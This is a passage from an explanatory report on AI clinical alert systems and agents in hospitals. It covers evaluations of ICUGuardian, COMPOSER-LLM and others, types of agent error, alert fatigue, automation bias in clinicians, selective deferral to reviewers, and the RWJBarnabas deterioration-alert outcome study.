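ICUGuardian missed 13 of the 61 treatments. The plan was the main source of these misses, though it is also one of the system's most useful parts. In seven cases, the agent had recorded the abnormality but concluded that the patient didn't yet meet the plan's criteria. For instance, one patient's blood was clotting poorly, but the agent didn't anticipate a plasma transfusion because the record showed no active bleeding. Three other misses came from errors in updating the patient's state or from alert decisions that didn't fit that state. Two came from the way the test dated or matched events, and one occurred because the fixed rule wrongly withheld an alert.

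False alerts were far more common. Of the 271 treatment alerts, 195 (72%) matched no eligible event. In 67 of these cases, the patient got the treatment at some point in the stay, but not as an eligible new start. For example, the test excluded planned treatments and those given around surgery. In the other 128, the patient never got the treatment. The developers found a relevant abnormality at the time of 83 of those 128 alerts, such as low blood pressure for a vasopressor alert. Those 83 alerts are understandable but not necessarily useful, since many intensive-care patients have abnormal readings and need no new treatment.

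At the same rate, a 20-bed unit would get about 17 treatment alerts a day, and about 12 of them would have no matching event. Deterioration alerts would add to this total.

ICUGuardian also answers questions about its alerts. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, graded 732 of its answers and found a serious error, such as an invented fact, an unsafe recommendation or a major omission, in 7.4% of them. The rate for the single agents was between 17% and 26%. However, the questions covered only events that the system had correctly flagged, so the results don't show how ICUGuardian explains its false alerts, where a convincing explanation could do the most harm.

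Three intensive-care physicians also asked 207 questions of their own. They had safety concerns about 2.4% of ICUGuardian's answers and 8.2% of those from a single agent using the same model. The physicians disagreed widely about quality, with one rating 19% of the answers ready to use as they were and another 79%.

### The physicians' review of alert times

Automatic matching scores an alert ten minutes before a treatment the same as one ten hours before it, provided both fall in the period when the need was recognisable. To judge timing, the same three physicians reviewed 46 alerts, each paired with the recorded start of the corresponding treatment. They saw the patient's record as it stood at both times, without knowing which time was the alert's, and rated how appropriate a warning would have been at each.

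Half of the alerts came at least 4.8 hours before treatment. The physicians rated the alert time acceptable in 83% of their 138 assessments. On a five-point scale, ratings averaged 3.70 for alert times and 3.49 for treatment times, but the difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.51). Alerts more than 12 hours before treatment averaged 2.73, below the acceptable level of 3, though there were only five of them.

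The review is good evidence that an alert several hours before treatment can be reasonable. It provides little evidence about false alerts, because every pair included a treatment that the patient received, which excluded the 128 alerts for treatments that never happened. The reviewers were also not independent of the project: according to the paper, two of its authors did the clinical evaluation, and they had also reviewed the reference events.

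### The limits of replay

The developers chose stays that were especially likely to contain reference events. An ordinary unit would have fewer events, so a larger share of alerts would probably be false. Each system also ran only once per stay.

The replay left out free-text notes, which real staff would have, to avoid revealing later diagnoses to ICUGuardian. In two of the three databases, it also released laboratory results when staff took the sample, not when the result came back. The agent could therefore use some results before any clinician could have seen them, which may have made its warnings look earlier than they would be in practice.

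A replay also treats what clinicians did as the right answer. In *RealICU*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2026) had senior physicians review moments from 94 intensive-care stays, knowing everything that happened next. Of 2,196 recorded actions, the physicians judged 72% best practice, 22% acceptable and 5% potentially harmful. An agent that correctly did not recommend one of the potentially harmful actions would lose marks in a replay.

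The most basic limit of a replay is that the agent can't change the record. Ruth Hale's stored readings would be the same whether or not the agent had sent an alert, so researchers can't learn from them whether a nurse would have responded, whether earlier treatment would have helped, or whether 12 unmatched alerts a day would have led staff to ignore the others.

### Using a language model to check other alerts

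COMPOSER-LLM uses a language model much more sparingly and has been tested on live patients. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, built it around COMPOSER, an existing sepsis model at two emergency departments of UC San Diego Health. COMPOSER scores each patient from 0 to 1 every hour. A score above 0.75 triggers an alert and a score below 0.5 does not. For scores in between, a language model searches the notes for signs such as fever, confusion or a positive blood culture.

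A formula then ranks sepsis against 18 conditions that can look like it. It multiplies how common each condition is by how often each observed sign occurs in it. The system sends an alert only if sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. In a test on past records, asking the language model directly whether a patient with an uncertain score had sepsis gave a sensitivity of 34%, compared with 72% for the full method.

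The researchers ran the system in silent mode on 754 emergency visits in May and June 2024. COMPOSER alone had a PPV of 25%. Adding the language model raised it to 58%, and sensitivity stayed at 71%. By those figures, false alerts fell from about 290 to 70.

The real improvement is probably smaller because the study counted true and false alerts by different rules. An alert for a patient with sepsis counted as true if sepsis was among the top five conditions, but an alert for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if sepsis ranked first, so one that ranked it third wasn't counted as false. The study also included only patients whose score had reached 0.5, so 18% had sepsis, compared with 4.1% at Michigan.

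Two physicians on the research team reviewed 50 of the false alerts and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. This is encouraging, but the system's design partly explains it, since a patient with an uncertain score gets an alert only if the notes suggest such an infection.

Adding a language model doesn't always help. *VitalAgent* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 90 hours of recordings from wearable heart monitors, which included 47 episodes of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. On their own, the detectors sent no alert for 35 of the episodes. Using a language model to assess urgency reduced that number to 32 but raised false alerts from 3.4 to 3.9 an hour, or roughly 14 extra false alerts for each extra episode caught. The paper concludes that the language model brought no clear net benefit.

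A high rate of false alerts matters less when nobody has to respond at once. In *Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record* (Miranti, Keyes and colleagues, 2026), an agent at Stanford read notes from 5,299 past operations to find surgical site infections. It flagged 1,722 cases, including all 146 infections that staff had identified, so its PPV was only 8.5%. Specialists would still have had about two thirds fewer charts to review. The saving may be smaller in practice because the hospital already uses other software to narrow the list.

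Sentinel, an agent from the remote-monitoring company AnsibleHealth, sorts blood pressure, oxygen and weight readings that patients take at home into four levels of urgency. It looks up each patient's history with up to 21 tools, at a median cost of 34 cents per reading. Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026), in *From Days to Minutes*, compared its ratings with the majority view of clinicians on 467 past readings. The agent caught 23 of 24 emergencies and rated 22.5% of readings as more urgent than the clinicians did. Individual clinicians caught 60% of emergencies, but they worked from prepared summaries, while the agent could search the full record. Most of the paper's authors work for AnsibleHealth.

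### Four kinds of error

Invented facts, lost context, tool errors and inconsistent runs can all produce a wrong alert, but they call for different remedies.

An invented fact is a statement that the record doesn't support, such as a positive result from a blood culture that nobody took. Invented facts or unsupported diagnoses appeared in 5.7% of ICUGuardian's graded answers and in 5.0% to 18.9% of the single agents' answers, so at least one single agent did slightly better without the shared memory. Requiring the agent to link each claim to a timestamped entry makes these errors easier to catch, because software can check whether the entry exists.

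An agent can lose context by forgetting a correct fact or placing it at the wrong time. Stanford's agent sometimes reported a new infection when the patient had undergone surgery to treat an existing one. Maintaining a record helps, but an agent can also hold on to old information for too long. Shen and colleagues built an agent with a structured memory, part of which stored its theories about the patient. When they removed that part from a version using the model Qwen3, the share of moments at which the agent recommended at least one suitable action rose from 53% to 60%.

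The results also show why an agent that gives good alerts may still give bad advice. With GPT-5.4, the agent with the structured memory identified at least one acute problem at 87% of moments, compared with 60% for an agent that retrieved relevant parts of the record. But on average, 47% of its recommended actions matched ones that the physicians had marked as dangerous, compared with 23% for the other agent. The agent with the structured memory tended to recognise part of a syndrome and recommend the whole standard treatment before ruling out reasons not to give it.

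Tool errors occur when an agent chooses the wrong tool or when a tool fails. If the blood pressure feed stops, for example, an agent might treat the absence of low readings as a good sign. Zhu and colleagues made some tools fail on purpose while their agent answered questions about heart recordings. When 30% of the selected tool outputs failed, the agent answered 78% of the questions correctly if it checked that each tool had worked, and 71% if it didn't. In three quarters of the agent's ordinary mistakes, the tools ran successfully, so more reliable tools would not have prevented them.

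An inconsistent agent gives different results for the same record. When Kim and colleagues ran Sentinel five times on each of 100 readings, 83 readings got the same urgency level every time. Small risks add up over repeated checks, so a 1% chance of a stray alert at each hourly check becomes a roughly even chance of at least one over 72 hours.

Risk scores can also jump from one moment to the next without new evidence. In *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data*, Keoliya, Choi and colleagues (2025) measured how fast scores changed between moments no more than ten minutes apart. The language model Qwen3-32B scored 10.7 on their measure of instability when predicting dangerously high potassium, while five models trained on patient records scored about 0.02 or less. Qwen3-32B still had a higher AUROC than two of the five, so a hospital that compared only AUROCs would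 not have noticed this instability.

Running the model several times and taking a majority vote can reduce inconsistency. COMPOSER-LLM does this with three runs for each sign it looks for. If each run has an 80% chance of detecting a sign and the runs are independent, the majority vote will detect it 90% of the time. But if the model usually misreads the note and each run has only a 30% chance, voting lowers the chance to 22%.

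## How clinicians review, override and over-trust alerts

Clinicians have to decide whether to believe each alert. After answering dozens of useless alerts, a nurse may dismiss one that matters. Nurses who have come to trust the system may also act on an alert that is wrong.

### From the page to the bedside

Duke Health in North Carolina uses a risk model to page nurses about patients who may be getting worse. DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute, described the process in April 2026. The model covers intermediate and stepdown units, which treat patients who need closer monitoring than a general ward provides but don't need intensive care. Every 20 minutes, it recalculates each patient's risk of deteriorating in the next 12 hours. At Duke University Hospital, the software pages the charge nurse of the Patient Response Team when a patient's risk exceeds the threshold. It then mutes alerts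 about that patient for six hours.

The page contains the patient's record number and bed, the risk category ("HIGH") and the time of the calculation. It doesn't include the reason for the rating, so the nurse has to look for one. Duke plans to add flags that suggest why a patient may be deteriorating.

At Duke Raleigh Hospital, the nurse who gets the page reviews the chart and then briefly assesses the patient in person. If the patient is actively deteriorating, the nurse calls the rapid response team and confers with the attending physician. If there is a concern but no emergency, the nurse tells the bedside nurse and the physician on first call. In both cases the nurse writes a note and adds the patient to the rounding list for the next 24 hours.

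The University Hospital's nurse gets 8.7 pages a day, and Raleigh's team gets 2.3. At 15 minutes per check, 8.7 pages would take a little over two hours. The University Hospital's system used to send more, with 3,966 pages about 1,437 hospital stays from late May 2025 to mid-April 2026, or roughly 12 a day. During that time the team lengthened the mute period from four hours to six and excluded patients on comfort care, which probably explains part of the drop.

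Duke previously tried automated alerts based on the simple NEWS score, which caused alarm fatigue among frontline nurses. The new system uses a different model and alerts different people, so any improvement can't be attributed to the routing alone. But *Dynamic early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration* cites several studies in which having a group such as specialist nurses filter the alerts seemed essential to avoid overloading the rapid response team.

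*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* compares several ways hospitals can deliver a prediction. The most common alert is a pop-up that the user must acknowledge before continuing, which gets attention but interrupts their work. A score on a dashboard doesn't interrupt anyone but is easy to miss. A ranked worklist suits a pharmacist or nurse who can work through it in order. Some sepsis alerts link to a set of recommended orders, which saves time when the alert is right but also makes it easier to treat a patient who doesn't have sepsis.

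In the four-system study of Epic's sepsis model, Wong and colleagues found that alerts were most frequent immediately after admission. Staff are usually already examining the patient and ordering tests then, so an alert is less likely to add anything.

### Alert fatigue and override rates

Alert fatigue is a decline in attention to alerts after many have proved unhelpful. It can begin reasonably, since a nurse who has checked 20 patients after alerts and found nothing wrong will expect the same of the next one. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that overriding can become a habit, which leads clinicians to miss alerts that could have prevented harm.

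Most measured override rates come from alerts that appear when a clinician prescribes a drug. Reported rates can rise above 90%, but they vary widely. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. Clinicians overrode 37% of the alerts overall, but the rate was 4% in emergency care and 52% in family and internal medicine. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a rule-based alert recommended treatment for high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 60% of the 1,243 alerts and put off another 15% until the next visit.

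None of these alerts is a risk prediction, and comparable rates for risk predictions are scarce. Software can count how often clinicians click the override button on a drug alert, but a nurse who gets a page, checks the patient and decides he is fine leaves no such record unless the hospital asks for one. Duke Raleigh's nurse leads are comparing the number of pages with the number of notes, which should give a rough response rate. Other evidence, such as the single changed treatment plan in the MARS-ED trial, suggests that risk predictions often have little influence. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* found that many trainees considered their hospital's sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful.

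Even an accurate override rate can't tell a hospital whether its staff are fatigued or judging well. At Michigan, 163 of every 188 sepsis alerts were false, so a clinician who judged every alert correctly would dismiss 87% of them. Suppose staff dismissed 90%, or 169 alerts. If they were judging well, they might have dismissed all 163 false alerts and only six of the 25 true ones. If they were dismissing alerts at random, they would have dismissed about 22 or 23 of the true ones. The hospital therefore needs to know how many true alerts its staff dismissed, and it can find out only by following up the patients.

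### When an override is justified

The overrides of the painkiller alerts may reflect good judgement. Of the 882 overrides, 845 were for patients who had already had a drug of this type. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for those patients and 4% of the alerts for everyone else. They overrode 30% of the alerts for patients who break the drugs down most slowly, compared with 39% for those with a milder problem. Past use without trouble is a sensible reason to continue, although it doesn't rule out later bleeding or kidney damage.

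Clinicians' stated reasons for overriding an alert are weaker evidence that the override was justified than the patient's record of what happened next. In the blood pressure study, clinicians said in 88% of overrides that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. All three are reasonable before prescribing a drug, but a clinician can pick a reason from a menu with one click and may not follow through. If the stated reason was to repeat the measurement, the override was justified only if someone did so, which the record can usually show.

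Clinicians are right to override some alerts every time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a suicide-risk alert that fired because of old entries on a patient's problem list, such as depression, rather than the reason for admission, and gave nurses no action to take. Another alert, meant for staff admitting patients to hospital, fired when outpatient clinicians opened the record. Asking staff to pay more attention to such alerts would be a mistake, because the rules that trigger them are faulty.

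The standard response to an alert can also be wrong for the patient, even when the alert is correct. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a sepsis alert for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse told Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and refused, because her kidneys might not clear the fluid and it could fill her lungs. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. The hospital declined to comment. If Hart's account is right, the override prevented serious harm.

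### What happens when clinicians get wrong advice

Automation bias is accepting a system's output with too little checking. Researchers measure it by giving some clinicians incorrect advice and comparing their results with those of clinicians who got correct advice or none.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease was to be a cause. They were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points with advice from a standard model and fell by 11.3 points with advice from a deliberately biased one.

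Earlier correct answers may make the problem worse by building trust. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers made up the suggestions, and few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong 30% of the time. The drop is still alarming, particularly because experience only partly protected readers.

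*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports the experiment that most closely resembles responding to a ward alert. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assessed ten past patients for an imminent emergency, using three technologies that combined AI recommendations and explanations in different ways. All three technologies improved participants' performance when the AI was most correct and worsened it when the AI was most misleading.

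A language model's fluent but wrong advice can mislead physicians. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The score covers all six cases, so if the whole difference came from the three with planted errors, it averaged about 28 points in those cases.

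Wrong AI advice does less damage overall when it is rare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help. They switched from a right answer to a wrong AI answer in only 12 (0.2%). But the AI was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264, and in at least 81 of those the pathologists had also been wrong on their own. That leaves at most 39 cases in which the AI was wrong and the pathologists had been right, and they adopted the AI's answer in 12 of them, or at least 31%. The trial is good evidence that the tool is accurate, but not that pathologists can catch its errors.

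Another real-world trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what the physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

Clinicians can also over-trust an alert system by assuming that patients it hasn't flagged are safe. Epic's sepsis model can miss four or more in ten cases, so a nurse who makes this assumption may check less often on a patient who is developing sepsis.

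### Explanations, training and warnings

Explanations did little to help clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues, which showed some of them the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. With the biased model, clinicians' accuracy fell by 9.1 points with explanations and 11.3 points without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some of the images highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density. These highlights gave clinicians the information they needed to reject the model's advice.

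Citations can make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, an agent that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answers to sources. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, then saw CORA's answers and sources and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and changes for the better outnumbered changes for the worse by nearly five to one.

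In 48 decisions, however, a physician started with the right answer and then saw a wrong one from CORA. The outcome depended heavily on whether the physician thought a source supported CORA's answer.

| Physician's view of the sources | Kept the right answer | Gave it up |
|---|---|---|
| No source supports CORA | 23 of 25 (92%) | 2 |
| At least one source supports CORA | 8 of 23 (35%) | 15 |

These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomise how supportive the sources were. A physician already inclined to agree with CORA may have judged its sources more generously. Still, the result is relevant to agents that link each alert to an entry in the patient's record. A link lets a nurse confirm that a blood pressure of 57 is in the record, but the alert's conclusion can be wrong even when the reading is genuine.

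Training doesn't appear to be enough either. The physicians in Pakistan had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and the planted errors still misled many of them. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

A warning attached to the individual case has shown better results. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three cases contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a red, amber or green light with an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage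 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The errors were also fairly easy to catch with the ratings, because the researchers had inserted them and other models weren't particularly likely to make the same ones. Real errors may be harder to catch this way. For example, if a laboratory result is missing from the record, all three raters will lack it too.

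### Handling the sure cases and deferring the rest

If clinicians can't check everything carefully, an agent could handle the cases it is likely to get right and pass the others to them. This is called selective deferral, and it depends on a good measure of the agent's reliability in each case.

Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, tested such a measure on 551 simulated consultations built from MIMIC-IV records. Their agent, which can run entirely on a hospital's own computers, questioned a simulated patient, looked up test results and made a diagnosis. The researchers ran each case five times and measured how closely the diagnoses agreed in meaning. Cases with agreement of at least 0.90, on a scale up to 1, stayed with the agent, and the rest went to a clinician.

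| | Right diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps the case | 269 | 3 | 272 |
| Clinician reviews it | 230 | 49 | 279 |
| Total | 499 | 52 | 551 |

The agent kept 49.4% of the cases and got 98.9% of those right. The cases left to clinicians contained 49 of the 52 errors, so about one in six cases they reviewed would contain an error, compared with one in eleven if they reviewed everything. This split uses their attention better and may also help them stay alert.

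Agreement between runs distinguished right diagnoses from wrong ones better than the model's internal probabilities did, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.75. When the researchers withheld the patient's initial history, accuracy fell from 91% to 70% and agreement also fell. For pneumonia, the internal probability rose even though accuracy had dropped. But five runs need about five times as much computing as one.

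The three remaining errors are the most worrying, because no clinician would have seen them. With so few cases, the true error rate among those the agent keeps could be as high as 3%. In 10,000 similar cases, the agent would keep about 4,940 and get about 54 wrong at the observed rate, or nearly 150 at the higher rate. Using ten runs reduced the confident errors from three to one and the share of cases the agent kept to 46.3%.

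At least one of the agent's confident errors came from the benchmark's labels. The agent's consistent diagnosis of epiploic appendagitis, an inflammation of fatty tissue on the bowel, matched the radiology report. It counted as wrong because the old coding system had no code for the condition and the hospital had used the code for diverticulitis. Other confident errors were real mistakes. On VivaBench, a harder set of published case reports, the agent settled on multiple myeloma for a patient whose high calcium came from an overactive parathyroid gland. At the strictest useful setting on that benchmark, it kept 32% of the cases and got one in ten of those wrong.

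This test covered diagnosis rather than alerts, and every patient in the main benchmark had one of seven diseases. An agent that monitors a ward will mostly see patients who have no condition to detect, and its results may be most consistent across runs when no alert seems needed. The system would then treat any patient it consistently misses as a sure case and never send that case to a reviewer.

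### Deciding how much review is needed

A follow-up from November 2026 asks how a hospital can decide in advance whether to let an agent keep any cases. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, had a small language model score the evidence at the end of each consultation. The model saw the history, examination and test results but not the agent's diagnosis or reasoning, so a persuasive argument couldn't raise the score. The hospital then follows these steps:

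1. Run the agent on 120 to 300 local cases with known diagnoses, and mark the half with the highest evidence scores as accepted.
2. If the accepted cases are accurate enough to be reasonably confident of at least 95% accuracy, use one run per case.
3. If they aren't, run each case five times and test the agreement between runs against the same target.
4. If that fails too, send every case to a clinician.

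On the same 551 cases that Zhang's team used, a single run was usually enough. The agent's answers were 98.9% accurate on the accepted half of cases, the same as with five runs, and a single run needed about 80% less computing. Patients with acute abdominal pain usually required five runs because the agent could misread the evidence on a single run, even when that evidence was sufficient. For one patient with gallstones, it did so on the first run but was correct on the other four.

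Running the agent repeatedly didn't help when evidence was missing. Among 181 patients with liver cancer at a Chinese hospital, the half of diagnoses that the procedure accepted was 98.9% accurate with complete records, 94.5% without the radiologists' conclusions and 84.6% without any imaging. With incomplete records, the agent gave some patients the same wrong diagnosis on all five runs. On VivaBench, no version of the agent met even a lower target of 90%, so the procedure sent every case to clinicians.

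The procedure is cautious, and small departments will find it hard to pass. With 120 test cases, about 60 fall in the accepted half, and a single error among them means failure. Partly for this reason, the procedure sent every liver patient to a clinician in 72% of simulated trials, even with complete records. Erring towards clinician review is probably right, but a hospital that bought the agent to save time would not save any when every patient is sent for review.

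### Added work and lost discretion

Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, interviewed 14 nurses and 11 physicians in Germany. Most had no experience with such agents and described what they expected. They hoped for less paperwork and more time with patients, but they also expected to spend time monitoring and correcting the software. "The work doesn't really go away. It just shifts," said one nurse. Another worried about never feeling finished, because the agent would keep running after the shift ended.

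Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in California, told Scientific American that roughly half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate each one, which takes them away from patients already known to be at high risk. The figure is one nurse's estimate, and it would be a lower false-alert rate than Epic's sepsis model had in the four-system study. Mitchell's complaint is mainly that nurses can't decide that another patient needs attention more urgently.

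At UC Davis Health, a chest sensor called BioButton tracked patients' vital signs and sent alerts to nurses. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, found the alerts too vague to act on. Nurses had been told that the sensor could help detect bleeding in the brain, but Beebe objected that slurred speech and drowsiness, which it did not measure, appear before changes in pulse or breathing. The hospital dropped the sensor after a pilot of about a year, saying that the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

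*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), an AI Now Institute report based partly on focus groups, argues that hospitals often expect nurses to take on untested tools without guidance on who is responsible for errors. The German interviewees assumed they would remain responsible. Several feared having to answer for actions they had not chosen, and some expected to lose control over their own work. Others thought their jobs would simply change, with more time spent supervising and handling exceptions.

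Alerts can probably also reduce work when they reach the right people. Stanford Medicine (2024) describes a model that alerts a patient's nurses and physicians together. Ron Li, the senior researcher, says this helps them connect more efficiently. A nurse who is worried about a patient then doesn't have to start by persuading a doctor to look at the chart. Duke's arrangement helps by giving the first check to a nurse whose job is to respond to such calls, rather than to one already caring for several patients.

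Mount Sinai's cardiac-catheterisation lab in New York says that Sofiya, an agent that phones patients before procedures, saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months, or about nine hours a week. A nurse at the hospital testified that colleagues still have to check Sofiya's work. If the 200 hours don't account for that checking, the net saving is smaller.

### What reviewers need

Staff time is the easiest requirement to calculate. Mass General Brigham's lower sepsis threshold would mean 42 checks a day in a department with 200 daily visits. At 15 minutes each, those checks would take ten and a half hours. A hospital that won't staff those hours should raise the threshold, because otherwise staff will decide for themselves which alerts to ignore. Before its system goes live, Duke Regional Hospital will set thresholds based on nurses' workload and the 119 alerts it logged over three months.

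Reviewers also need evidence that they can judge without relying on the agent's argument. For a deterioration alert, this means the readings that triggered it, when staff took them, how they have changed, and which expected results are missing. Reviewers also need to see the patient. Hart noticed the catheter at the bedside, and no summary of vital signs would have shown it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred more to an AI when its output was harder to check, so reviewers may rarely use evidence that takes 20 clicks to find. Nurses could also record their own assessment before opening the agent's proposed diagnosis, so that the hospital could compare the two.

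A nurse who finds an alert is wrong must be able to act on that. Hart had the evidence but needed a passing doctor to settle the dispute. Under a better protocol, a clinical objection would pause the order and bring in a physician at once. Nurses also need to be able to call for help without an alert. Modi (2026), in *Beyond Terminator Narratives*, points to implanted defibrillators, which shock a patient's heart without anyone's approval. Doctors accept them partly because they can set the limits in advance, override the device and inspect its record afterwards. A defibrillator responds to one kind of signal, so its limits are much easier to define than those of an agent that searches whole records.

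Reviewers can't improve if they never learn how their decisions turned out. A charge nurse who dismisses an alert should be able to find out whether the patient went to intensive care the next day. The hospital should follow up a sample of dismissed alerts, as well as patients who deteriorated without an alert. If an agent handles some cases alone, clinicians should also review a random sample of those, because its confident errors would otherwise go unnoticed. Morey and colleagues recommend measuring how well people and AI perform together on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly. A hospital could do this before launch by having its nurses review past cases, including several the model got wrong, and counting how many of those errors they catch.

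## Whether alerts improve patient outcomes

An alert helps a patient only if it arrives before staff know about the problem and prompts them to do something that works. To improve outcomes overall, that benefit must outweigh any harm from diverting resources, such as a nurse's attention or an intensive-care bed, from other patients. Sensitivity, PPV and AUROC don't measure whether an alert meets these conditions.

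Suppose a hospital's system sends 500 alerts a month, and 100 of them are true. Staff are already treating 50 of those 100 patients. Among the other 50, the alert changes treatment for 25. If the change saves one in ten of those 25, the system saves two or three lives a month. A more accurate model that found the same 100 patients with 250 alerts would halve the number of alerts staff have to check, but it wouldn't save more lives unless staff used the extra time to help other patients.

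In the MARS-ED trial, an accurate score barely changed treatment. A warning can also come too late to use. Health Data Management's *Emory expanded AI fall alerts to five hospitals* (2026) describes a sensor that its maker estimates gives 30 to 60 seconds' warning before some patients get out of bed. That is enough time only if a nurse is free and close to the room. Emory Healthcare expanded the system after a pilot unit recorded fewer falls, but the pilot's design can't separate the sensor's effect from that of the workflow around it.

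### The RWJBarnabas study

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital system in New Jersey, uses the Epic Deterioration Index to summon critical-care staff. The index combines 31 items from a patient's record, including vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age, and updates the patient's score every 15 minutes. The Hospitalist describes it as an ordinal logistic regression, a relatively simple statistical model fitted to past records.

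The health system began with a pilot at its main teaching hospital in 2023. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the team first adjusted the alerts because they were oversensitive, then set three score bands: green up to 30, yellow from 31 to 59 and red from 60. It also chose to send red alerts to the rapid response team rather than to the bedside nurse or attending physician. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, adds that the alerts go to the team's mobile devices. The software withholds them for patients already getting intensive or comfort care, and for those who had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

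The evaluation, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that after the hospitals introduced the system, the share of high-risk stays with a rapid response activation rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, and the share of high-risk patients who died in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. The odds of death were 18% lower after adjustment for patients' risk.

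A before-and-after comparison can't prove that the alerts drove the reduction, because anything else that changed between the two periods could also have lowered the death rate. Pennic nevertheless writes that the study "proved" it. The hospitals also trained staff, raised awareness of deterioration and added alerts inside the record as well as the messages to the team, and the researchers credit the combination. RWJBarnabas was still moving its hospitals onto Epic's record system during the pilot, so some of the earlier data may come from months when staff were learning new software.

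The later patients also seem to have been somewhat less ill, since the odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures but by 18% after adjustment. Adjustment can correct only for differences that the record captures. For example, if nurses who know about the score measure vital signs more often, more patients with a brief bad reading will cross 60 and count as high-risk. If 231 of 1,000 high-risk patients die, adding 242 patients who cross the threshold briefly and survive would lower the death rate from 23.1% to 18.6% without preventing any deaths. There is no evidence that this happened at RWJBarnabas, but it could happen in any study that selects patients by a score that staff can influence.

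The size of the effect is also a reason for caution. An 18% fall in the odds from a starting rate of 23.1% means about 33 fewer deaths per 1,000 high-risk patients. Activations occurred in 122 more stays per 1,000. If those extra activations produced the whole benefit, roughly one in four prevented a death, which would be an extraordinary effect for a bedside visit. Some of the benefit may have come from earlier visits to patients the team would have seen anyway, and some probably came from the training.

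Deaths in hospital can also fall if more dying patients go home or to a hospice. The study followed only high-risk patients, so it could not measure whether other patients waited longer while the team answered alerts.

### Better comparisons without randomisation

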